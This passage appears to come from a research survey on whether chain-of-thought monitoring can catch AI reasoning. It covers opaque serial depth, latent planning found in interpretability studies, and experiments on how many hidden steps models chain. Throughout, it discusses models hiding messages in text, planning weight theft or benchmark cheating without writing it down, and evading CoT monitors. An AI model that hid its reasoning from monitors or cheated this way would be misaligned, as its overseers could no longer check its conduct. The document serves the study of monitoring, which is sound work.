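Experiments like these require a finished model, and they leave room for argument. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose rules that a developer could apply before training begins. They published a first version on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in September 2026. A node counts as a readable bottleneck under these conditions:

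- The model first learned to produce its outputs there by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- The outputs are still limited to the tokens from that training, apart from a few markers with a fixed meaning.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data, such as an encoding of its own activations.

They separately state another condition, which they think follows from these. Training adjusts a model's weights by working backwards from its errors through the computation. The condition is that this process must not pass through the tokens, because it could then adjust them in tiny ways that help the next layer but mean nothing to a person.

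A computation has NLS depth of at most D (the letters stand for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated) if some circuit can represent it with no unreadable path longer than D. The gates may compute any function of two 32-bit values, and the circuit may have up to 10²⁶ of them. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens, this comes to roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

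where the brackets mean rounding up. If the 60-layer model has vectors of length 8,192 and reads a million tokens, its NLS depth is about 60 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 5,340. These figures are not comparable with those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. More powerful gates can merge several operations into one, and with their help Sheffield and colleagues bring Gemma 3 1B down from 4,490 to 1,954.

Across open-weight models, NLS depth correlates strongly with the number of layers, but Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are notable outliers. Kimi-K3 replaces some standard attention with a component that carries a running summary of the text, and Sheffield and colleagues consider its extra depth somewhat concerning for monitoring. They attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high figure to a flaw in their definition. Each of its 61 layers performs two long normalizations, which each add 100 to the depth, for a total of 12,200.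 Each normalization handles just 16 numbers and has no learned parameters, so it could not conceal serious reasoning.

In open-weight models, depth has grown slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. Under established scaling laws, that number should grow with the square root of training compute, so depth should grow with the eighth root. If compute keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will grow about 22% a year and double every three to four years. No open-weight reasoning model had an NLS depth above 17,000. The depths of closed models are not public, but Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any had more than twice that.

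This is mildly reassuring for the argument about dangerous tasks. Developers have made models reason longer mainly by having them write more, and a CoT monitor can read what they write. But this trend holds only while models stay close to the standard design.

### Designs that carry hidden states forward

Several proposed architectures let a model send its activations back to the lower layers without turning them into text. The table shows the effect on the 60-layer model over 1,000 steps or tokens, counting layers as in the first example. The figures are simple arithmetic.

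| Design | What the model carries forward | Longest unread path |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Written tokens, and activations that only higher layers can use | 60 |
| Recurrent depth, four loops | Hidden states, sent through the stack four times before each token | 240 |
| Recurrent blocks in place of attention | A hidden state that moves along one position at a time | about 1,060 |
| Continuous thought | The final hidden state, used as the next input instead of a token | 60,000 |
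| Full-bandwidth transformer | A hidden state alongside each written token | up to about 60,000 |

A continuous-thought model such as Meta's COCONUT can run through 60,000 layers of reasoning without producing a readable token, where a standard model would produce 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate the 60,000 by multiplying the depth of one forward pass by the number of reasoning steps. They leave open whether people could learn to interpret the vectors that the model passes between steps. If people could, the figure would fall again, as it did for DiffusionGemma.

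Full-bandwidth transformers pose another problem for a monitor because they still write text. A CoT monitor would have 1,000 ordinary-looking tokens to read while a second channel carried hidden states past every one of them, and writing those tokens doesn't shorten the unreadable path through that channel.

Recurrent depth is harder to classify. A 60-layer model that runs its stack twice has about the same depth as a standard model with 120 layers, so modest looping stays within the familiar range. But a developer can raise the number of loops far more easily than the number of layers, and at the historical rate a doubling of depth is worth several years of growth. One variant also shares stored activations between loops, and its depth then grows with every token. (Whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses loops is in dispute.)

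A hidden state that passes from token to token can add fewer steps than this. Sheffield and colleagues find only a moderate increase for Mamba models, which normally run this way, because a mathematically equivalent calculation handles the tokens in parallel. An agent that stores activations in a permanent memory and later reads them back has no fixed limit, since each stored item can build on earlier ones, but notes saved as text do not have this effect.

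### How far below the bound a model works

A safety case can use a model's depth to set an upper limit on what the model can do without writing out its reasoning, which tests without written reasoning can't do. But that limit can be far above what the model actually manages.

The theft of model weights in the earlier invented example took sixty dependent steps. If each layer could complete one step, a 60-layer model would have just enough depth to plan the whole theft without writing anything down. If each step took five layers, the model could plan only twelve steps before it had to write something. The architecture doesn't determine which of these is closer to the truth, so we can't conclude from depth alone that a model has to write anything down for such a task.

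Training determines how much of the available depth a model uses. In Mouseli and Moayedi's file task, the agent could tell whether a file was locked by checking whether the number of announcements about it was odd or even. A shallow network can solve this kind of problem in parallel, yet Qwen3-8B often got it wrong without written reasoning. It had enough depth but hadn't learned the method, or didn't apply it. Training can also help a model use more of its available depth. Some methods teach a model to fold several written steps into one forward pass, and Sheffield and colleagues note that these methods leave NLS depth unchanged. In the terms used earlier, c rises but its upper bound stays the same.

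Depth also doesn't measure how much computation a model does in parallel. If many agents exchanged hidden states, they could do far more unread computation than a single agent of the same depth. Sheffield and colleagues suggest tracking the total computation in any group of models that communicate without readable text.

Low depth also doesn't mean that the text stays legible. Redwood's rules deliberately count a chain of thought as a readable bottleneck even if it turns to gibberish during ordinary reinforcement learning, because nobody can know before training how legible the text will be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a transformer could in principle hide undetectable messages in normal-looking text, and that training a model to do this would probably work eventually. Sheffield and colleagues considered requiring the text to remain legible but are weakly against it, because the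 requirement would give developers a reason to train the chain of thought to look like clean English, which could make it a less accurate record of the reasoning.

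## Interpretability studies: plans found inside the forward pass

A model's depth limits how long a hidden chain of computation can be, but doesn't show whether the model uses that computation to plan. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computation, look for plans in the activations. The best-documented plans are tiny, such as choosing the last word of a line of verse before writing the line. They matter for monitoring because a model that can choose an ending and write towards it in verse could do the same in a chain of thought.

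### Reading activations and changing them

To probe a model, researchers record its activations at some point in a text and train a small separate model (the probe) to predict the later output from them. If the probe succeeds on texts it hasn't seen, the activations held information about the future output. In a causal intervention, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes. One common method, activation patching, copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. If the output then shifts towards what the model wrote on the first prompt, the model was using the copied information.

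Only an intervention can show that a model uses a plan. Halfway through a bread recipe, for instance, a probe could probably predict that the word "oven" will appear soon. The activations would only need to encode that the text is a bread recipe, and the model might not settle on the word until it gets there. (Developers can also run probes as monitors, where a correct prediction may be useful even if the model never uses the information.)

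Hanna and Ameisen found that the two methods can give very different results. They gave several models the opening sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence introducing a new animal. A probe could often predict the animal from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. For Llama-3 8B, with four possible animals, the probe's F1 score was between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect. But when Hanna and Ameisen patched in activations from a story that had produced a different animal, fewer than 10 percent of the new sentences contained that animal, and most still contained the original one. Other researchers had treated this kind of probe success as evidence of planning.

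The patch covered only one token position, so a plan spread over several positions could have survived it. But the sentences didn't look planned. In one, the words before "fox" were "a small, curious", which could describe almost any animal.

Interventions can also mislead, because researchers often amplify an internal signal to several times its normal strength. This shows what effects the signal can have, but perhaps not what it does in ordinary use.

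### A rhyme chosen at the line break

The best-known example of latent planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing up to the last word and only then looking for one that rhymed and made sense.

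They traced the choice of "rabbit" with an approximate copy of the model built from 30 million features, internal signals that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. Several of the features behind "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The word "it" had activated features for its rhyme sound, and those had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features helped produce the word.

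Because the copy of Haiku is imperfect, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also tests the finding on Haiku itself. The researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and strengthened a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at one token position at a time. This affected the final word only when they intervened at the line break.

Lindsey and colleagues also found that the planned last word shaped the words before it. They traced the word "like", in the middle of the line, back to features for comparisons, which the "rabbit" features had activated. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model chose wording that led up to "habit" instead.

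They then injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. In some of these lines, the earlier words lead up to the ending. After a first line about moonlight, the model had originally written about a peaceful night, but with "green" injected it wrote about a meadow. In other lines, the injected word doesn't fit what comes before it. After a first line about a bot named Claude, the model wrote that the bot "tried to be helpful and green". The 70 percent figure is therefore good evidence that the injected features set the ending, but weaker evidence that the model usually writes towards it.

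It is also unclear how often Haiku plans without intervention. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed the planning in the other poems, or the model may sometimes write without planning. They estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and their published examples come from these successes.

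### How planning grows with model size

Hanna and Ameisen based their definition of latent planning on the Haiku study, to which Ameisen had contributed. The definition has two conditions, which they call forward planning (a plan causes the later word) and backward planning (the plan shapes the words that lead up to it). They looked for both in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

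The main test used 458 descriptions like the one of the accountant, 105 of which called for "an". When "a" was correct, all five models chose it more than 80 percent of the time, but this is weak evidence of planning because "a" is far more common in English. The two smallest models never chose "an". Accuracy on the "an" descriptions rose with model size and passed 80 percent only at 14 billion parameters.

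A small model might fail this test because it can't think of the noun. A second task makes a similar explanation unlikely, at least for sums. The models read that there were 5 dogs and that 4 left, and had to continue with "there is" or "there are". The small models got the right number but didn't use it early enough to choose the verb, so they wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

When the researchers then switched off the features for the planned noun, models that had correctly chosen "an" became less likely to do so. When they multiplied those features by five in cases where a model had failed, the probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. So the middle-sized models seem to have much of the mechanism already, but far fewer of the planning features become active in the cases they get wrong.

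Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature makes "an" more likely directly, by mere association. When they changed the planning features while holding the other features fixed, the effect became much weaker, so much of it must pass through other features, such as those for choosing an article. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, but that explanation works less well for "there is 1 dog left", where the verb and the number don't form a familiar unit.

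The ability is inconsistent. In Spanish, where the models had to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun, none got "la" right more than 60 percent of the time, and interventions had little effect. Chinese puts a measure word before many nouns, like "head" in "four head of cattle". On ten Chinese sentences, replacing the planned noun with another produced the matching measure word in at most about half the cases. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan one kind of task at a time, starting with those that most reduce their training errors.

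Couplets require more planning, and even the 14-billion-parameter model did little of it. It rhymed about 60 percent of the time, mostly by retrieving the rhyme sound from the end of the first line as it neared the end of the second, then writing a word to match. When the researchers strengthened the features that mark the approaching end of a line, every model except the smallest produced a rhyme more than two words early, and sometimes went on to produce more rhymes.

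Swapping the features for one rhyme sound with those for another changed the rhyme in about 40 percent of cases in the larger models, which meets the forward condition. To test the backward condition, the researchers removed the last word from both the line a model wrote after the swap and its original line. If the model had shaped the new line to suit the new rhyme, that line should have made the rhyme easier to complete than the original line did, but there was no clear difference. The forward result is also weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because the rhyme sound is already in the prompt, and a model that only retrieved it at the last moment would pass.

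The largest model also showed hints of planning a phrase around a later word. In a few couplets, a feature for a word such as "night" was active shortly before the model wrote "in the night". Strengthening such features in unrelated stories sometimes made the model write a whole phrase leading up to the word, but only about 10 percent of the results contained the word, made sense and had wording adapted to it.

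Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why planning might develop late. In early training, a model predicts each word of a text that someone else wrote. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it makes one error and then continues from the correct word. A model that learns by reinforcement from its own outputs has to continue from the "a" it wrote and find a noun that fits, so it could face more pressure to plan. If so, the training behind current reasoning models may encourage latent planning in a way that parameter counts don't capture.

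### Information that is present but unused

Other models may handle the carrot couplet differently from Haiku. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller open model from Google, which completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They found no feature that represented "habit" early and also influenced the words leading up to it. Features for the sound and for compulsion ("had to grab") seem to have combined at the very end to produce the word.

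*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared probing with patching in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters, to see how common planning at the line break is. Ma and Rui used probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. In the largest model of each family, these probes did clearly better than probes on the first token of the new line. This advantage tended to grow with model size, and in Gemma-3 it rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

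The patching results are quite different from the probe results, which alone might suggest that all three families learn to plan as they get bigger. Ma and Rui used pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". The table shows the rates for the larger models when Ma and Rui copied all layers at one position.

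| Model | Activations copied at the rhyme word | Activations copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Copying at the rhyme word works in every model, as expected, because it effectively changes the word the model has to rhyme with. Copying at the line break works only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models apparently go back to the first line when they produce the rhyme, which agrees with Hanna and Ameisen's account of Qwen-3. A probe can read the rhyme at the line break in these models, but they don't rely on it there. Size alone can't explain the difference, because Llama-3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B.

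In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the rhyme information from the rhyme word to the line break. At around layer 30, patching the rhyme word stopped having an effect and patching the line break began to have one. Five attention heads did most of the transfer. Patching the rhyme through those five alone produced 90 percent of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. Patching through random sets of heads had no effect.

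These rates come from only five pairs of prompts, and at the best layer the success rate ranged from 40 to 90 percent between pairs. A second method that used far more data found the same contrast between the models, so that contrast is fairly secure. Its implications for planning are less certain, because Ma and Rui didn't test whether the information at the line break shapes the middle of the line. Gemma-3-27B therefore meets the forward condition but hasn't yet been shown to meet the backward one. They also leave open whether the model uses this information in normal operation or only responds to it when someone inserts it.

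A model with no plan at the line break might store one elsewhere. Ma and Rui cite steering experiments by Maar and colleagues, who located the planning site of most open models up to 30 billion parameters at the last word of the first line. Whether a rhyme sound stored there is a plan or just a memory of the prompt depends partly on the definition of a plan.

### How far ahead models plan

In ordinary prose, activations hold little readable information about specific later words. When Ma and Rui ran their probes on general text, accuracy fell steadily as the target token got further away, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guessing common words.

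Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in 60 short programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B could solve. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element. After naming the list, the model wrote a comma, which makes sense only if instructions for sorting will follow. A feature that promotes "1", the index of the second element, was already active eight tokens before the "1" appeared. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. On similar tasks the model improvised, and sometimes it switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next.

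Their criteria are somewhat lenient. Suppressing a feature has to change the next token, remove the planned token and change something in between. A suppression that merely disrupted the model could do all of that, as long as the output stayed fluent. In another task, they trace a "2" in a formula to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the task description, more than 160 tokens earlier. That feature may have mattered only for understanding the task, not for planning the "2", because the first layer has had almost no chance to compute anything.

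In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied chains of thought directly. With a probing method called Tele-Lens, they used the activations at a token in the reasoning to try to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer. They applied it to Qwen3-32B and to a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on the test problems, which came from 12 sets. They expected the model they had trained to show the most foresight.

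In one problem, the models had to determine whether a certain digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list, and they counted through the list in writing. Until they reached the last digit, the probe gave the correct answer a probability of about 50 percent. Right after the last digit, the probability rose to 97 percent for the specially trained model and 94 percent for Qwen3-32B. As with the locked files, a shallow network can solve odd-or-even problems in parallel, so the models had enough depth to work out the answer in advance, but the probe found no sign that they did. A path-finding problem gave a similar result.

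On commonsense and general-knowledge questions, by contrast, the probe could often pick up some information about the answer within the first few tokens, which Xu and colleagues call a gist. On almost all the problem sets, this gist was less accurate than the answer the same model gave when it had to reply without reasoning, so it looks more like a first impression than a worked-out solution.

The other predictions also had a short range. For the specially trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally fell after that. The probe could predict further ahead on problems with a very regular solution. It could predict the length of the reasoning well only where that length follows from the length of the question.

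Xu and colleagues describe the models' planning as myopic. This is encouraging for CoT monitoring because it suggests that the model works out the answer to a multi-step problem as it writes. But all of this evidence comes from probing, and when a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form the probe can't detect or be spread over several positions. Still, the same probe recovered the answer almost perfectly once the model had finished counting, so it could evidently detect an answer the model had reached.

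The results on easy questions are less encouraging. Xu and colleagues let a model skip its reasoning whenever the probe's confidence was high from the start. Qwen3-32B could skip it on 16 percent of the commonsense questions and 12 percent of the general-knowledge questions, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. On those questions, the model mostly didn't need the reasoning it had been writing out, so a monitor can't rely on it.

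Claims that models plan further ahead tend to concern something vaguer than a specific answer. Hanna and Ameisen discuss a 2025 study in which Nicky Pochinkov tried to decode the topic of a new paragraph from models' activations just before they started writing it. In another study from that year, Dong and colleagues tried to predict from the prompt's activations what a model would put in a story. Both studies treated successful decoding as a sign of planning, an inference that Hanna and Ameisen's animal experiment calls into question. A model can represent a text's general direction without having chosen any of the steps.

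A model may need only a rough direction for some kinds of misbehaviour. Deciding to cheat on a benchmark is a simple choice between two options, and it may be more like forming an early gist of the answer to a commonsense question than like working out the result of a long count.

### From planning a word to planning a harmful action

To choose "rabbit", the model only has to find the rhyme sound, pick a word that has it and suits the subject, and steer the sentence towards that word. Stealing a company's model weights takes far more steps. The rhyme experiments don't measure how many dependent steps a model can chain together without writing them out, so they are little help in estimating c.

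These studies show how a model could keep a plan once it has one. In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme is available at the line break from around layer 30, and higher layers at every later position can read it. In principle, a simple intention stored this way, such as leaving out a login check, could last through a long text that never mentions it. Revising a stored plan is harder because each update has to happen in a higher layer than the last. Gemma-3-27B has only 62 layers, so after a limited number of updates it would have to work out the plan again from the text. Plans that must adapt to the result of each command are therefore much harder to keep hidden than fixed intentions.

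Planning a rhyme also involves no concealment, and the plan becomes visible as soon as the line ends. The Haiku research comes closest to concealment in its cosine example, where the model worked backwards from a user's suggested answer. A reader commenting on Anthropic's summary of that research suggested that faking a chain of thought is a special case of planning ahead, because in both the model starts with the end and then finds steps that lead to it. The two are similar, but the same mechanism may not produce both. Planning was patchy in the Qwen-3 models, where one model could plan ahead to choose a grammatical article but not to write a couplet.

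A harmful action also does not need a stored plan. Llama-3.1-70B looks back at the first line when it needs a rhyme. An agent could likewise re-read its situation at each decision and find the same opportunity to cheat. Its chain of thought would contain no plan because none existed, and intervening on any single earlier thought would not reveal one.

An experiment on the hypothetical coding agent could separate these possibilities. Researchers would write two versions of its task that differ only in how the benchmark chooses a file. In the first, the benchmark always loads the same file, so the agent could cheat by storing the result for that file. In the second, it picks a file at random, so this cheat would not work. Researchers would put the same bland sentence about caches into the agent's chain of thought in both versions, copy the activations at that sentence from the first version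 into the second, and let the agent continue. If the agent then stored the result for the one file, the copied activations must have carried the plan to cheat, even though a CoT monitor would have read the same words in both versions. If it wrote an ordinary cache, it probably went back to the benchmark script to decide what to do, as most models go back to the rhyme word.

This would test only forward planning. A test of backward planning needs a cheat that requires preparation, such as setting up a table of results several steps before it is useful. Researchers would check whether the copied activations make the agent take those preparatory steps. They would then give the steps to a fresh run with normal activations to see whether they make the cheat easier to complete, much as Hanna and Ameisen did with their altered lines of verse. Researchers could measure how far ahead the hidden planning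 reaches by increasing the distance between the preparation and the cheat from two dependent steps to five and then ten.

In a realistic agent, the relevant activations may be hard to find, because no single word marks the decision to cheat. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from a pattern of activations that corresponds to a general action, such as refusing a request or making a particular suggestion, and tracing its causes backwards. They note that few researchers have tried this. The method also requires tools for breaking activations into features, and few such tools exist for large open models.

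A negative result would be hard to interpret, since the agent might spread its plan over many positions or keep several copies of it. Researchers could partly address this by first training a model to carry out the cheat without mentioning it, and checking that the method detects the plan there. If the method misses a plan they know exists, its failure to find one in an ordinary model is very little evidence that there isn't one.

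## Controlled tasks: how many hidden steps models can chain

The argument about dangerous tasks depends on c, the largest number of dependent steps a model can chain without writing. To measure c, researchers need problems with a known number of steps, which ordinary benchmarks rarely provide. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.5 got 98.5 percent of four-digit multiplications right with no written reasoning. Nobody can convert that score into a value of c, because a model can multiply many pairs of digits in parallel and may have learned shortcuts that replace several steps with one. On published questions, it may remember the answer.

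Researchers therefore build artificial tasks where each step depends on the result of the previous one and the score expected from guessing is known. Most of the evidence comes from finding a path through a small graph and chaining facts together.

### A star graph worked by hand

A star graph has a central node, the source, and several branches of equal length. The model gets a shuffled list of links, the source, and a target at the tip of one branch. It has to name the first node on the way to the target. Here is a small example with three branches of three nodes each:

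- Links: 61–29, 7–42, 94–10, 3–61, 15–88, 7–56, 42–15, 7–3, 56–94
- Source: 7
- Target: 29

The source, node 7, links to 42, 3 and 56, so the answer is one of those. The links near the source don't help to choose between them, because each of these nodes has exactly one further link and all the branches are equally long. Working backwards from 29 is easier, because only one link contains it, and that link leads to 61. The other link containing 61 leads to 3, and the other link containing 3 leads to the source, so the answer is 3.

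That took three look-ups, each of which could begin only when the one before had finished. A model that can't complete all three can do no better than guess among the source's neighbours, which is right a third of the time. Researchers make the problem harder by lengthening the branches. They also give every graph new random labels, so the model can't have memorised the answer.

The graphs are symmetric to remove clues that would let a model answer without searching. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) reports that on less regular graphs, models that answered directly relied heavily on one such clue, the number of links leading into each candidate answer.

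### How deep the models got

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis published the largest set of star-graph results in *The Depth Ceiling* (April 2026). They measure depth as the number of nodes on each branch, so the example above has depth three. They left out depth two because a model could then copy the answer from the only link that contains the target.

Each model trained on graphs of a single depth and received feedback only on its final answer. The training answers never included the intermediate nodes, and no model trained on shallower graphs first.

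Raw accuracy is hard to compare between graphs, because guessing works half the time with two branches and a tenth of the time with ten. The researchers therefore converted accuracy into a skill score. If A is the share of graphs a model gets right and k is the number of branches, then

Skill = (A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Skill is 1 for perfect performance and about 0 for guessing. A model that is right 70 percent of the time has a skill of 0.4 with two branches but 0.67 with ten.

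The experiments used graphs with two, three, four, five and ten branches. A depth counted as reached if the model beat guessing for at least one of these branch counts, at a strict significance threshold of one in 100,000. A model can still reach a depth with low accuracy, since 26 correct answers on 100 graphs with ten branches are enough.

| Model | Training or prompting | Greatest depth reached |
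|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | From scratch on 100,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on 100 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The range is narrow given how much the models differ in size. Qwen2.5-7B has thousands of times as many parameters as the small transformer but reached no greater depth. It could handle ten branches, though, while the small transformer failed with ten branches even at depth three. The difficulty comes from depth rather than the size of the graph, since GPT-4o failed on graphs with two branches of six nodes (13 nodes in total) but solved graphs with ten branches of three nodes (31 in total).

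The trained models also failed abruptly, with most scores close to either 1 or 0. During training, the small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the source, which gives chance accuracy. Then it either jumped to near-perfect accuracy on new graphs or started memorising the training graphs. A version with 32 layers instead of eight still failed at depth four.

The exact figures are uncertain. Qwen3-32B solved depth-five problems with four or five branches but failed with two, three and ten. GPT-4o failed only with four. Four branches are not inherently harder than five, so these gaps look like luck in individual training runs. More runs or more data might have changed the maximum depth the models reached. The researchers limited GPT-4o to 100 training graphs because of cost, and although they doubt that more data alone would change much, they can't rule it out.

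OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so the researchers instead showed it three solved graphs of the same shape, with its hidden reasoning turned off. Its average skill was 0.82 at depth five and 0.63 at depth six. It still beat guessing at depth seven, but not at depth eight.

Without solved examples, GPT-5.4 reached depth five, only one step deeper than GPT-4o. Progress looks faster in the skill scores, with average skill at depth four rising from about 0.22 for GPT-4o to 0.86 for GPT-5.4. That increase would matter more than the extra step to a company worried about a four-step hidden plan.

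The researchers also trained models to write out the route back from the target, which in the example is 29, 61, 3. After about 20 training updates, the larger models solved graphs of depth 20, the deepest tested. The same models had failed at depth six or earlier when they had to answer immediately. A CoT monitor could follow every look-up in the written route.

### Finding a strategy and carrying it out

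Models that had learned to solve graphs of depth five could also solve some graphs of depth six, seven and eight, which they had never seen in training. Models trained directly on those depths never did better than guessing. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis describe this as a gap between discovering a strategy during training and executing it afterwards.

The fine-tuned models were also limited in how many steps they could execute. When they failed on deeper graphs, they often named a node on the correct branch but too far from the source, apparently because they had worked back from the target and stopped too soon. Such answers made up 95 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's errors.

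Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, explain why discovery is so hard. They trained models to write the whole path from the source to the target. Standard training gives the model the correct earlier tokens, so once the path begins 7, 3, the model can find 61 by following the link onward from 3, without using the target. Only the first choice, between 42, 3 and 56, requires looking ahead.

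The models learned the easy look-up and chose the first node at random. With five branches, they were right about a fifth of the time, even after fitting up to 200,000 training graphs perfectly. When Bachmann and Nagarajan forced a model onto a wrong branch, it nearly always followed that branch to the end. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) repeated the basic experiment and again found chance performance.

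Once a model has learned the shortcut, only predicting the first node can still train it to search, and a partly correct search usually earns no credit. If the model could try any of ten operations at each step, a four-step search would have 10,000 possible sequences of operations, and an eight-step search would have 100 million. A sequence with one wrong operation usually ends at an arbitrary node, so it scores no better than one in which every operation is wrong. Under simplifying assumptions, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that the time needed to learn the task grows exponentially with the number of steps.

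A result in Saparov et al. (2024), *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, seems at first to contradict this. They trained a six-layer transformer on 883 million graph problems that required up to 20 steps of lookahead, with each number of steps equally common. The model solved nearly all new problems of this kind in a single forward pass. It was tiny, but it had one advantage over a language model because each token could draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones.

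The difference comes from what the models trained on. Saparov and colleagues mixed shallow problems with deep ones, so their model could learn a short search first and then extend it. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis deliberately left out the shallow problems. Bachmann and Nagarajan's models didn't have them either, and their graphs were too deep for a small model to solve without them. Bachmann and Nagarajan count the source node in a path's length, so their five-node paths correspond to depth four, where the small transformer in *The Depth Ceiling* also failed.

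Saparov and colleagues also worked out how their model searched. At each node's position in the text, the model stored the set of nodes reachable from that node. Each layer merged these sets, so the distance they covered could double with each layer, from one step to two, four, eight and so on. Five doublings cover 32 steps, which is why six layers were enough for 20. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves a similar doubling for a related kind of search.

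This makes it harder to measure c with star graphs. Tracing the path back from the target takes as many rounds of computation as the graph is deep, while merging takes only about the logarithm of that number. A model that solves a graph of depth 20 may have needed only five or six rounds. Graph depth is therefore a fair measure of hidden serial work only if the model works backwards one link at a time. The attention patterns of the small transformer in *The Depth Ceiling* suggest that it did so on graphs with several branches, but nobody can inspect GPT-5.4 in the same way.

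A curriculum (training that includes easier versions of a problem) also has limits. After training on problems of up to 12 steps, Saparov's model could solve problems of 13 and 14 steps but no longer ones. As the graphs got larger, fewer training runs succeeded, and adding parameters didn't help. Writing out the search made the task easier to learn, but large graphs remained difficult.

Ordinary training is somewhere between these experiments. Internet text mixes easy and hard problems, which should help a model build up a strategy, but problems that require long silent searches may be rare in it. Rarity mattered in Saparov and colleagues' experiments. When they generated graphs at random, problems became exponentially rarer with depth, and a model trained on those graphs did poorly even at five steps.

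Developers can also teach a model a strategy in writing and then train it to work without the written steps. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis removed the written nodes one at a time from their small transformer's training, after which it could solve graphs of depth six with two branches without writing out the steps. With more branches, it only reached depth three. This is worrying for monitoring because the model had first learned the strategy in readable text. Penalising long chains of thought might unintentionally have a similar effect, though this experiment didn't test that.

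### Chaining facts from memory

The prompt of a star-graph problem contains all the information the model needs, but other questions require it to combine facts stored in its weights. To combine two facts, the model has to recall one and use it to look up the other. Researchers call each look-up a hop. "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" takes two hops, first from the song to John Lennon and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono.

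A correct answer to this question isn't good evidence of hidden reasoning, because many web pages mention "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together. The model may have learned that association directly and answered without first identifying Lennon.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled this out by using invented facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in a city called Showing", which never appeared in the same document. For 450 such sets of facts, training also included the combined question (here, where Russ's spouse was born), so the models had many examples of the skill. They then tested the models on 243 other sets.

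The models recalled the individual facts and did well on the combined questions when they could write the middle step, but they performed at chance when they had to answer immediately. For the two open models, the correct answer was no more likely than an answer taken from another question.

Silent reasoning looked less limited when Balesni and colleagues made up only one of the two facts. For instance, they taught Llama 3 8B that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. The model had learned about Scala's creator in its original training. Across 63 types of question, it answered about 20 percent correctly without writing out any reasoning. It knew the second fact only about 65 percent of the time, so it made the connection in roughly a third of the cases where it could have. No document had linked the fictional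 person to the answer, so the model must have combined the facts itself.

Models also sometimes succeeded when both invented facts appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt among ten unrelated sets of facts. An agent planning misbehaviour will often have the important facts in its prompt. For example, the coding agent described earlier can read in the benchmark script that the test always loads the same file. Balesni and colleagues therefore doubt that recalling trivia is a good model of the reasoning that matters for safety, and they recommend testing whether agents can complete harmful tasks without written reasoning.

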